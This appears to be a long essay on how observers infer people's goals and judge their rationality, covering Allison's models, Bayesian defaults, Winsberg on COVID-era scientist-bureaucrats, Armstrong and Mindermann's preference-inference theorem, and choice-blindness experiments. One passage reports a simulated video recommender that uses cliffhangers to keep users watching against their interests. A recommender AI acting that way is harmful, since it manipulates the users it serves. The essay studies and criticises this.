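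Treating a government as one agent is sometimes reasonable. Allison applied his models to the American blockade of Cuba because a small group had chosen it under extreme threat, which should make it fit Model I better than almost any other decision. President Kennedy's advisers spent most of a week comparing six options, from doing nothing to invading. They were attracted to a quick air strike until the Air Force said it could not guarantee to destroy every missile. One participant described the group as "fifteen individuals on our own, representing the President and not different departments". We have much better grounds for attributing a goal to a government when we know which options its leaders compared and why they rejected all but one. Horelick and Rush had no such record of the Soviet decision.

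A poor fit between an action and its supposed goal does not prove that routines or bargaining produced the action. According to the MIT notes, we never have to accept an organisational explanation, because we can always attribute different goals or beliefs to a rational agent. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Allison's criticism of Model I still holds, because it requires only that routines or bargaining could have produced the action. If they could have, we cannot infer from a state's presumed goal of security that each of its actions is a means to security.

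### The default as a starting probability

The safest way to use a default goal is to treat it as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose that 90 per cent of shops seek profit. A shop that seeks profit has a 0.05 probability of refusing a good offer for its premises, because its owner may be careless or may have hopes that we don't know about. For other shops the probability is 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a shop which refuses is seeking profit is

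(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.105 ≈ 0.43.

Suppose 1,000 shops all receive such an offer. Of the 900 that seek profit, 45 refuse, and of the other 100, 60 refuse. So 45 of the 105 refusals come from shops that seek profit. A single refusal therefore makes the default goal, profit, less likely than not, even though nine shops in ten have it.

The answer depends heavily on the kind of shop. Suppose 99 per cent of the branches of large chains seek profit but only half of independent bookshops do, and the probabilities of refusing are the same as before.

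| Kind of shop | Probability that it seeks profit | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of a large chain | 99% | 89% | 41% |
| Any shop | 90% | 43% | 6% |
| Independent bookshop | 50% | 8% | Less than 1% |

An independent bookshop is also a shop, so an observer could start from either 90 or 50 per cent. He should generally use the narrower kind if he has good figures for it, but the narrower the kind, the fewer examples he will have. He also has to find out how many shops seek profit without inferring it from the fact that they are shops. Checking their accounts or asking the owners would help.

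The last column is based on the assumption that, once we know a shop's goal, we learn nothing more from its first refusal about whether it will refuse again. That is often false. If an owner seeks profit but wrongly expects trade to double next year, she will probably refuse every offer until then, and we will learn little from her second refusal that we did not learn from the first. How much we learn from a refusal also depends on the circumstances. If the would-be tenant is known for not paying his rent, perhaps half of the shops that seek profit would refuse him. One refusal would then lower the probability that a shop seeks profit only slightly, from 90 per cent to about 88.

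A default goal is useful only if analysts are prepared to give it up, and no evidence can lower a probability that starts at 100 per cent. Analysts who use Model I and explain every failed prediction as a Soviet mistake are in effect treating the default goal as certain.

### Scientists with administrative power

Niskanen's work belongs to public choice theory, which explains what officials do by their personal incentives as well as by the public good they are supposed to serve. Winsberg (2025), in *Bureaucratic science*, applies this approach to "scientist-bureaucrats", his term for scientists who run public agencies or whose funding and advisory posts tie them closely to policy. He argues that during the COVID-19 pandemic some of them kept legitimate disagreement out of public debate, and that their stated concern for the public good does not fully explain this. He proposes that they also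 had incentives to seem important and virtuous to the public, to have political influence, and to protect the resources they had won for their research.

Winsberg's first case is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists criticised lockdowns and proposed protecting the most vulnerable instead. Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an e-mail to Anthony Fauci, who led its institute for infectious diseases. Collins asked for "a quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises. Winsberg notes that between 2005 and 2008 American experts had openly disputed whether measures such as closing schools would work in a pandemic, and whether mathematical models could show that they would. The sceptics had mostly prevailed. In 2020 governments adopted these measures based on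 such models, and the experts who favoured them gained great influence. Politicians rely on experts partly to relieve them of uncertainty, so in Winsberg's view these experts had an incentive to present serious doubts as fringe opinions.

The second case concerns the origin of the virus. Early in 2020, several virologists wrote privately that an escape from a laboratory was likely or that they were undecided. In March they published an influential paper concluding that the virus had most likely arisen naturally. Winsberg suggests that they had reason to stay on good terms with Collins and Fauci, who could influence which research received money. If people had blamed a laboratory, governments might have frozen funds for some virology and regulated the rest more strictly, so senior officials had a reason to discourage the idea. Winsberg acknowledges that he can't read minds and that the evidence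 about the officials' motives is incomplete.

These scientists may also have sincerely believed they were protecting the public. In an emergency, acting together quickly may do more good than continuing to debate. Winsberg accepts that this might justify restricting debate in March or April 2020, but not in October, when he thinks the initial crisis had passed. This judgment is too hasty, because no vaccine was yet available in the United States and the country's deadliest months of the pandemic came the following winter. An official who thought the declaration would cost lives had an urgent reason to want a published reply to it, regardless of the effect on his own influence.

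Collins later gave some support to this explanation. In 2023 he said that people in public health had made the mistake of attaching "infinite value" to stopping the disease and saving a life, and none to the disruption of people's lives. Winsberg takes the remark as a sign that Collins had understood there was room for legitimate disagreement. But Collins was looking back after three years, and the mindset he described would have left him seeing very little room for it. His words fit a sincere and overly narrow goal at least as well as they fit a desire for influence.

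The private messages are stronger evidence for Winsberg, because we would not expect scientists who only wanted to inform the public to sound so much more certain in print than in private. But one of the virologists worried in those messages about the political uproar that would follow if anyone serious accused China of an accidental release. He might have played down his doubts to preserve international cooperation, which would still be misleading but aimed at the public good. The authors also said publicly that new data on pangolin viruses had changed their minds. Winsberg replies that they agreed, in private and in testimony, that these data could not settle the matter.

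To compare the explanations, we would have to ask how likely each piece of conduct was under each goal. This is hard for Winsberg's explanation because he defines self-interest so broadly that almost anything a scientist did could serve it. It includes her moral image of herself and her loyalty to her profession as well as her career. More revealing evidence would come from cases in which the incentives clearly conflicted with the public good, such as an official defending a view that was likely to cost her agency its money.

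*Bespoke science* (2025) applies similar reasoning to politicians. It argues that many governments set up new scientific committees during the pandemic because they could control them more easily than standing agencies. A scientist's sincere advice may still reflect politicians' incentives, because politicians can choose advisers whose opinions suit them.

Winsberg says he is analysing institutional incentives rather than inner motives. If so, incentives may work in science much as profits do in Alchian's account of firms. Agencies may promote and fund people who honestly hold convenient views, and those people need not be seeking influence or money. Their goal would then be the one they stated, to protect the public, and judging their instrumental rationality would mean asking whether discouraging dissent was a sensible way to do that, given what they believed at the time.

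## Can behaviour alone distinguish an unusual goal from a failure?

When someone's behaviour does not serve the goal people expect her to have, she may be failing at that goal or succeeding at a less familiar one. For example, a scientist who discourages debate may be trying to protect the public and doing it badly, or she may be successfully protecting her own influence. People who infer goals from behaviour alone hope that enough observation will show which it is. Those who rely on declarations, interpretation or default goals think an observer needs something more. This is the first disagreement among the four views, and some formal results bear directly on it.

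### Redescribing the options

Thoma's coffee drinker, who has tea instead on the morning of an important meeting, is consistent if "tea before a meeting" counts as a separate option. Her flatmate can't avoid this extra detail by supposing that she doesn't mind which she drinks, because he knows that on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it and she had to look for it. She therefore strictly preferred coffee one day and tea the next.

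Economists include the time of year when describing what a shopper buys, so that she doesn't seem to contradict herself whenever the season changes. But it is not obvious how much detail to add. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argued that if options can be redescribed without limit, any pattern of choices counts as consistent.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains the argument using Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we treat "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the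 mountains" as different options, he has a single ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, home instead of the mountains.

We can always make an agent's choices consistent by labelling every option with the menu it appears on. No option then appears on two menus, so no choice from one menu can conflict with a choice from another. Similarly, a shopper who breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference no longer does so if we count apples on Monday and apples on Tuesday as different goods.

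Broome considers two ways to stop this. We could count two options as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any description, but require people to be indifferent between options when the differences give them no reason to prefer one. Under either rule, someone has to judge what it is reasonable to care about. We might accept Maurice's worry about looking like a coward, but not another man's explanation that he avoids Rome only when his hotel room number is even. Broome is arguing against the moderate Humean, who follows Hume in holding that reason can criticise combinations of preferences but never a single preference. A moderate Humean cannot accept either rule, so Broome concludes that she must allow any pattern of choices or stop being a Humean.

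The philosopher James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, then the distinction matters to him and his choices make sense. If he never noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care, he is irrational. Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong answer for Mauricette, who makes the same choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She prefers skiing to staying at home however we describe staying at home, so she fails the test, although her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every option whose description mentions the alternative, but then people would have to compare a great many imaginary options to count as rational.

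Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether the description is a good one. This seems right, and it is a reasonable defence of the moderate Humean, but it doesn't help an observer who has only behaviour to go on. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "home instead of Rome", because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home is no longer home instead of Rome. To find out what he cares about, we have to ask him or make an assumption about him.

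### Planners and reward functions

Redescribing the options can make anyone's choices consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a similar problem arises even when everyone agrees on the options.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants, and gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the agent's skill, bias and error. Together they produce the agent's policy π, which is what the agent would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π. They ask whether an observer who already knows the whole policy, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching, can work out p and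 R.

Behaviour alone can't distinguish an unusual goal from a failure, because for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, so it fits the behaviour whatever the agent wants.

Suppose a man eats the cake whenever someone offers him a choice of cake or fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs give three explanations of his behaviour.

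| What he wants | Score for cake | Score for fruit | How he chooses | Is he instrumentally rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To eat cake | 1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the highest score | Perfectly |
| To avoid cake | −1 | 0 | He takes whatever has the lowest score | Not at all |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | He eats cake whatever the scores are | There is no goal to test |

All three explanations predict that he will eat the cake tomorrow and the day after, and so do others. If he eats cake whatever the scores are, we could just as well suppose that he wants to eat fruit or to learn Portuguese.

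If an observer could assume that the man always takes whatever has the highest score, they could work out the scores by watching him in enough different circumstances, apart from harmless differences such as doubling all of them. That is why it seemed useful to see whether the bookseller would agree to sell phone cases. But the test depends on her choosing reasonably well. Without that assumption, new circumstances don't help, because the planner covers them too.

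A wrong guess about a person's goal can harm that person. Suppose a friend does the man's shopping and doesn't know whether cake is worth 1 to him and fruit −1, or the reverse. If she always buys cake, he may lose 2 points a day. If she tosses a coin, he will lose 1 point a day on average in either case, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind, which Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

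If their ways of choosing take the same effort, natural selection could not favour the man who wants cake over the man who wants to avoid it but chooses as badly as possible, because both eat exactly the same things. So we can't rule out the second man by arguing that creatures that always did the opposite of what they wanted would have died out. A more careful argument is that many human biases were sensible ways of saving effort in the surroundings in which people evolved, so we could work out people's goals by treating them as rational in those surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't.

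### Simplicity and the choice of language

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't identify an agent's goal from its behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. The method fails even though the idea of a man who hates cake and always chooses as badly as possible seems needlessly complicated.

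Suppose that the shortest program for a man's whole policy is 1,000 characters long. Any planner and reward function that fit his behaviour contain his policy, because we can recover it by applying the planner to the reward function. If the instruction to do so takes 10 characters, no such explanation of his behaviour can be shorter than 990. The explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does consists of his policy, an instruction to give a score of 1 to the action his policy produces and 0 to every other action, and an instruction to take the action with the highest score. If the two instructions together take 30 characters, this explanation is 1,030 characters long, which is close to the minimum. The explanations that he wants the opposite of what he does, or that he wants nothing, are about as short.

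A sensible explanation might be that he likes cake, wants to lose weight, and gives in when he is tired. This explanation has to produce the same behaviour and also specify how much of that behaviour comes from his goals and how much from his weakness. If that takes another 200 characters, the sensible explanation is less simple, which counts against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. They do not prove it, but support it with evidence of how complicated human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of somebody's choices would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are errors. One psychologist found that Americans and Indians explained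 the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a sensible explanation depends on who gives it, it must contain information that is not in the policy.

A second result doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we take any explanation that fits, reverse all the scores, and make the planner treat every score as its opposite, the new explanation fits equally well and is only a few characters longer or shorter. So even if we found the sensible explanation of the man's behaviour, simplicity would give us almost no reason to prefer it to one on which he hates everything he seems to like.

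All these lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. The lengths in any two languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but there is no limit on how long that program can be. In many other problems the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually rule out the wrong theories. Here they never do, since all the explanations make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A language that made ordinary human goals easy to describe would solve the problem, but its designer would already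 have to know which goals are ordinary.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, because Armstrong and Mindermann show how to make the strange explanations run almost as fast as the policy itself. If we looked only for the simplest goal, we would conclude that the man wants nothing, and if we looked only for the simplest way of choosing, we would conclude that he wants whatever he does. Even if we required the goal and the way of choosing to be equally complicated, we could suppose that he wants nothing at breakfast and that at dinner he wants whatever he does.

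People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as choosing well. Some are so obvious that people hardly notice them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They suggest that programmers often add such assumptions to their systems without realising it, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in the data.

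Leaving such assumptions out can do harm. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends videos. Five features of each video appealed to users' preferences, and another five, such as cliffhangers, kept them watching without giving them anything they valued. When the system had complete information about users and was designed only to get them to finish videos, they did so about 77 per cent of the time, but were left worse off than if they had done something else. They were better off when a system chose the videos they would like best, although they finished only 46 per cent of the time. The simulation does not show how common such tricks are, since Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance how well they would work. It does show why a company should not assume that people want whatever they finish watching.

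### Diners who pass a doughnut shop

One way to add assumptions is to list known human mistakes and work out which goals, combined with those mistakes, would best explain what people do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They wanted to avoid misjudging people such as a man who smokes every day but wishes to stop and regrets each cigarette. A model that treated his smoking as a preference could predict it very well and still be wrong about what he values.

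In their main example, Alice is walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. There is a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, but on the way she passes one of the doughnut shops and eats there instead. Her route seems to be a mistake whichever she wanted. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

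Evans and colleagues explain it by hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give much less weight to a reward if they must wait even briefly for it. In a simple version, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this would take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but would prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

We can see how this explains Alice's lunch by supposing a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the café is worth V. When she sets out, the nearer doughnut shop is 2 steps away and the café is 5. She heads for the café if V/6 is more than 10/3, that is, if V is more than 20. Three steps later she is at the door of the other doughnut shop, and the café is still 2 steps away. She gives in if 10 is more than V/3, that is, if V is less than 30. So she likes the café meal between two and three times as much as a doughnut,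 even though she ate the doughnut.

This conclusion is precise for one walk, but it depends on how steeply she discounts. If a reward d steps away counted for 1/(1 + d/2) of its full value, V would have to be between 17.5 and 20. If she didn't discount at all, no value of V would explain her route, and we would need another explanation, such as that she didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open or that she prefers the other branch. Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable many combinations of goals, beliefs and discount rates are, given the agent's route.

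The researchers compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people first saw walks that suggested the diner liked the café. They then saw either a route like Alice's or the route of a more far-sighted diner who takes the long way round to avoid the doughnuts. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another experiment, judges without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

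In the most important comparison, the same diner took three walks, eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once. A program that left out temptation would infer that the diner preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of the 50 judges also thought the diner preferred it. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points either way, so the result is also consistent with an even split. It does show that many people don't assume a person wants what she chooses most often.

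Even perfect agreement with the judges would not show that the program was right, because the diners were imaginary and there was no fact about what they wanted. The judges' answers and the program's may rest on the same assumptions. The most important one is that discounting belongs to the planner and not to the reward function. Alice wants the café more when she sets out, and the doughnut more when she can smell it. To say that she made a mistake at the door, we have to give more weight to what she wanted earlier, or to what she would want if neither meal were closer. That is reasonable for someone who has resolved to eat healthily, but much less so for a tourist who sets out for a museum, passes a street market and happily spends the afternoon there.

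### The inner rational agent

Many economists have hoped to avoid listing mistakes one by one. They ask instead what a person would choose if she made none. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this approach, the choices people would make under those conditions reveal their true preferences, and any departure from them is an error.

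Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational chooser inside each of us, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology, and they doubt that such a chooser exists. In one experiment they discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups faced the same choice of what to take home, but the median value was 3.12 dollars for the choosers and 7.12 dollars for the sellers. The students' valuations depended on whether they had been given the mug first, which shouldn't matter, but we can't tell from this whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

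Infante and colleagues describe a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but knows everything, never reasons wrongly and has perfect self-control. The economists' approach works only if SuperReasoner would choose the same food wherever it was on the counter. But suppose he considers all he knows about health and pleasure and finds that it does not settle which food is better. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. If someone insists that a rational person must always rank the options, he can make up a ranking, but there is no reason to think Joe had that ranking all along.

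Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends the economists' approach, offers a partial answer by treating preferences as judgments about which option is better, all things considered. A cake's position on the counter is no reason to think it better to eat, so nobody could sensibly judge cake better than fruit only when it is at the front. Infante and colleagues accept this, but they point out that although it prevents SuperReasoner from having two conflicting preferences, it does not give him a preference between cake and fruit.

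Their discussion of the statistician Leonard Savage shows how much depends on what a person already accepts. Savage considered two choices between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. The prizes, in dollars, depend on which of a hundred numbered tickets someone draws.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |
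| 2 to 11 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Like many people, Savage first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Together, these preferences broke the rules of his own theory of rational choice. When he set out the prizes by ticket, he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, and that for the other tickets the two choices are the same. So he asked himself whether he would give up 500,000 dollars for a 10-to-1 chance of 2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched his preference to gamble 3, and felt that he had "corrected an error".

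Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they deny that he had to change it in that direction. Someone who felt surer about gamble 4 could have kept that preference and given up gamble 1. He could also have rejected the rule that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant, since gamble 1 is the only one that guarantees a prize. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put Allais's problem to people, who disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

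The criticism works well against the general claim that everyone has a complete and consistent set of hidden preferences, but it does not show that we can never identify a mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different prices. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to choose the cheapest one. We can safely call this a mistake because we can assume that people would rather pay less for the same electricity. Infante and colleagues also think it may be reasonable to see a conflict between two systems in a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to stop. Neither judgement requires knowing how the person would rank everything else. The nurse who is saving for a flat is similar, because we can judge her late-night shopping against a plan she actually made.

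When there is no such plan, Infante and colleagues recommend a more modest aim. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. She needs some basis for a decision, so she can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

### Regret, correction and changed circumstances

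Most people would try to settle the matter by looking at more of a person's life. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants to win money and is relying on the odds. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and thinks from his manner that he has the tens. These explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win. But if we saw her play when she knew what Bob was holding, we would soon learn which goal she had.

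The man who always eats the cake might give us similar evidence, but each kind is useful only if we assume something about him.

| What he does | Why it suggests that he was failing | Another explanation | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| He groans after every slice | People regret missing their goals | He thinks his thin brother expects him to groan | His regret is sincere and concerns his own goal |
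| He stops when his doctor explains the risks | He had been eating cake out of ignorance | The doctor has given him a new goal | He wanted to be healthy before he saw the doctor |
| He eats fruit when the cake is in another room | He takes cake only when it tempts him | He likes cake, but not enough to fetch it | His choice away from temptation shows what he wants |

These are all reasonable assumptions in many cases, and together they can make one explanation much more likely than the others. If the man groans when he is alone, asked his doctor about his weight before he knew the risks, and pays somebody to keep cake out of his house, it would be unreasonable to insist that he is getting what he wants. An interpreter who applies the principle of charity makes assumptions of this kind.

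But groaning and visiting the doctor are also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything the man would do. We could still suppose that he wants to eat cake and then groan, or that he wants nothing and does all these things anyway. We rule out these strange explanations by assuming something about what groans and visits to the doctor mean. That assumption isn't available to someone who thinks that goals can be found from behaviour alone, and anyone who accepts it and uses behaviour as evidence has in effect adopted the interpretationist's view.

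Changing a person's circumstances raises a further difficulty, because it may change the person too. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertisements. A company shows someone an advertisement, sees that he buys the product, and concludes that he likes it. He may like it, or the advertisement may have led him to act against a goal he still has, and the purchase fits both explanations. To choose between them, we need some idea of which influences help people pursue their goals and which interfere, and purchase records don't contain that information.

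The theorem concerns only what an agent would do, so it doesn't cover evidence about how the agent works inside. If Alice, the poker player, were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would still have to be sure that a variable called "probability of winning" represented that probability. If Alice were human, we would have to work out what her brain states represent, which is much harder.

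We could instead ask her what she is trying to do. Within the theorem, her answer is one more action, and the strange explanations can fit it as easily as they fit her other actions. In ordinary life, though, we assume that an honest person's answer has some connection with what she is trying to do, and psychologists can test how close that connection is.

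## How far people's statements match what they do

A man tells his sister that he is giving up smoking, and lights a cigarette the same evening. He may have said it only to end an argument. He may have believed it, but only wished to be a non-smoker. Or he may be trying to give up and doing it badly. He has fallen short of a goal only in the last case. In the other two, the cigarette doesn't count against his instrumental rationality, because he was never trying to give up.

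The four views on identifying goals disagree about how often each of these explanations is right. Judging people by their declared aims works only if insincerity and mistakes are fairly rare. Someone who infers goals from behaviour has to attribute most mismatches between what people say and what they do to insincerity or mistakes. An interpretationist can accept any mixture of explanations, but needs a way to tell which one applies in each case.

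Plans, sacrifices and regret, like those of the nurse who was saving for a flat, suggest that a person really has a goal but pursues it badly. Someone who mistakes a wish for a goal will say the same thing to everybody but show few of these signs. An insincere speaker should lose interest in the goal once he gains nothing by professing it. Few studies look for all these signs, and the most famous one is not about goals.

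### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

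Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by relying on general beliefs about what influences such choices, not by looking inward and finding the cause. The position of a stocking does not seem a likely influence. Experiments on bystanders support this conclusion. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, yet their participants insisted that the others had made no difference. People who only heard a description of the experiments predicted the same, so taking part seemed to give participants no extra knowledge of the cause.

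The stocking experiment tests what people know about the causes of their choices. The shoppers' goal was to pick the best pair, and nothing in the results suggests that they were wrong about that goal. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who cite the experiment against introspection are mistaken about what introspection should reveal. They expect people to introspect the causes of a decision, when the proper object is the decision itself.

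Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the experiment has limits even as evidence about causes. Some shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking foolish, which would make them insincere rather than mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

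The result does matter when a person has two goals that would each explain what she did. The bookseller may love her shop and also want to spite the tenant. If Davidson is right that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her refusal, then she has to identify a cause to say which goal she acted on, and she may instead name a motive that seems likely for a bookseller. So we should trust her more about which goals she has than about which one led to a particular choice.

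Another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss comes closer to showing that people can be mistaken about their own attitudes. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had defended. But when Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. If goals can change in the same way, someone who has given up a goal may sincerely say that she never had it.

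### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each, and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

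Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the swapped photo. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

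*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports similar results from Singapore, where 32 people did the experiment on a computer. Participants reported 17 per cent of the swaps at the time. But when the researchers later asked whether there had been any problems with the task, the share of participants who had reported at least one swap rose to three quarters. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these late reports may have been guesses.

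*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether people who explain a choice they did not make have noticed that it was swapped. If they noticed and kept quiet, their explanations were insincere rather than mistaken. The researchers showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs, swapped eight of each person's choices, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps.

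Ten of the 41 had said nothing about any swap. All ten later claimed to have noticed, and nine said they had thought the swap was part of the experiment. Eight admitted they had made up reasons for pictures they had not chosen. One participant looked at the wrong picture, exclaimed that they had not chosen it, and then explained the choice anyway.

The evidence that people noticed swaps without reporting them was much weaker with faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. Memory may explain part of the difference, because they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they *had* reported. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up as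 an explanation for his participants' silence. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no support for the idea that people accept swaps because they tend to yield to social demands.

Some people in these experiments were probably mistaken and others were probably being polite, in proportions that depend heavily on the design. The choice was trivial in either case, since a participant's later plans didn't depend on remembering which of two strangers she preferred. People are better at catching changes to their own questionnaire answers, though still not very good. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly moved 161 such answers more than halfway along the scale, on average, and participants corrected 61 per cent of them during discussion.

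Taya and colleagues also found that a swap can change what people want for a while. Later the same day, participants preferred the faces they had chosen to the ones they had rejected, but by a smaller margin if the faces had been swapped. This difference was gone about two weeks later. Giving a false explanation of their choice may therefore have made that explanation slightly truer.

### What a stronger intention achieves

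Psychologists have also measured the gap directly, by asking people what they intend to do and then checking whether they do it. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour across 422 studies. Stated intentions therefore accounted for about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

The correlation between intentions and behaviour may exaggerate the influence of intentions. People who already run every week tend to say they intend to run next week, but they might have run anyway, out of habit. To get round this, researchers can randomly assign some people to a programme that strengthens an intention and see whether they then behave differently from the rest. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran, combined 47 such experiments.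 The programmes raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person in a programme had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of those outside it, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

Most of the gap comes from people who say they will do something and then don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Much less comes from people who do what they said they would not. We would expect this pattern if failing at a goal is easy and succeeding by accident is rare, but also if people like to claim respectable goals.

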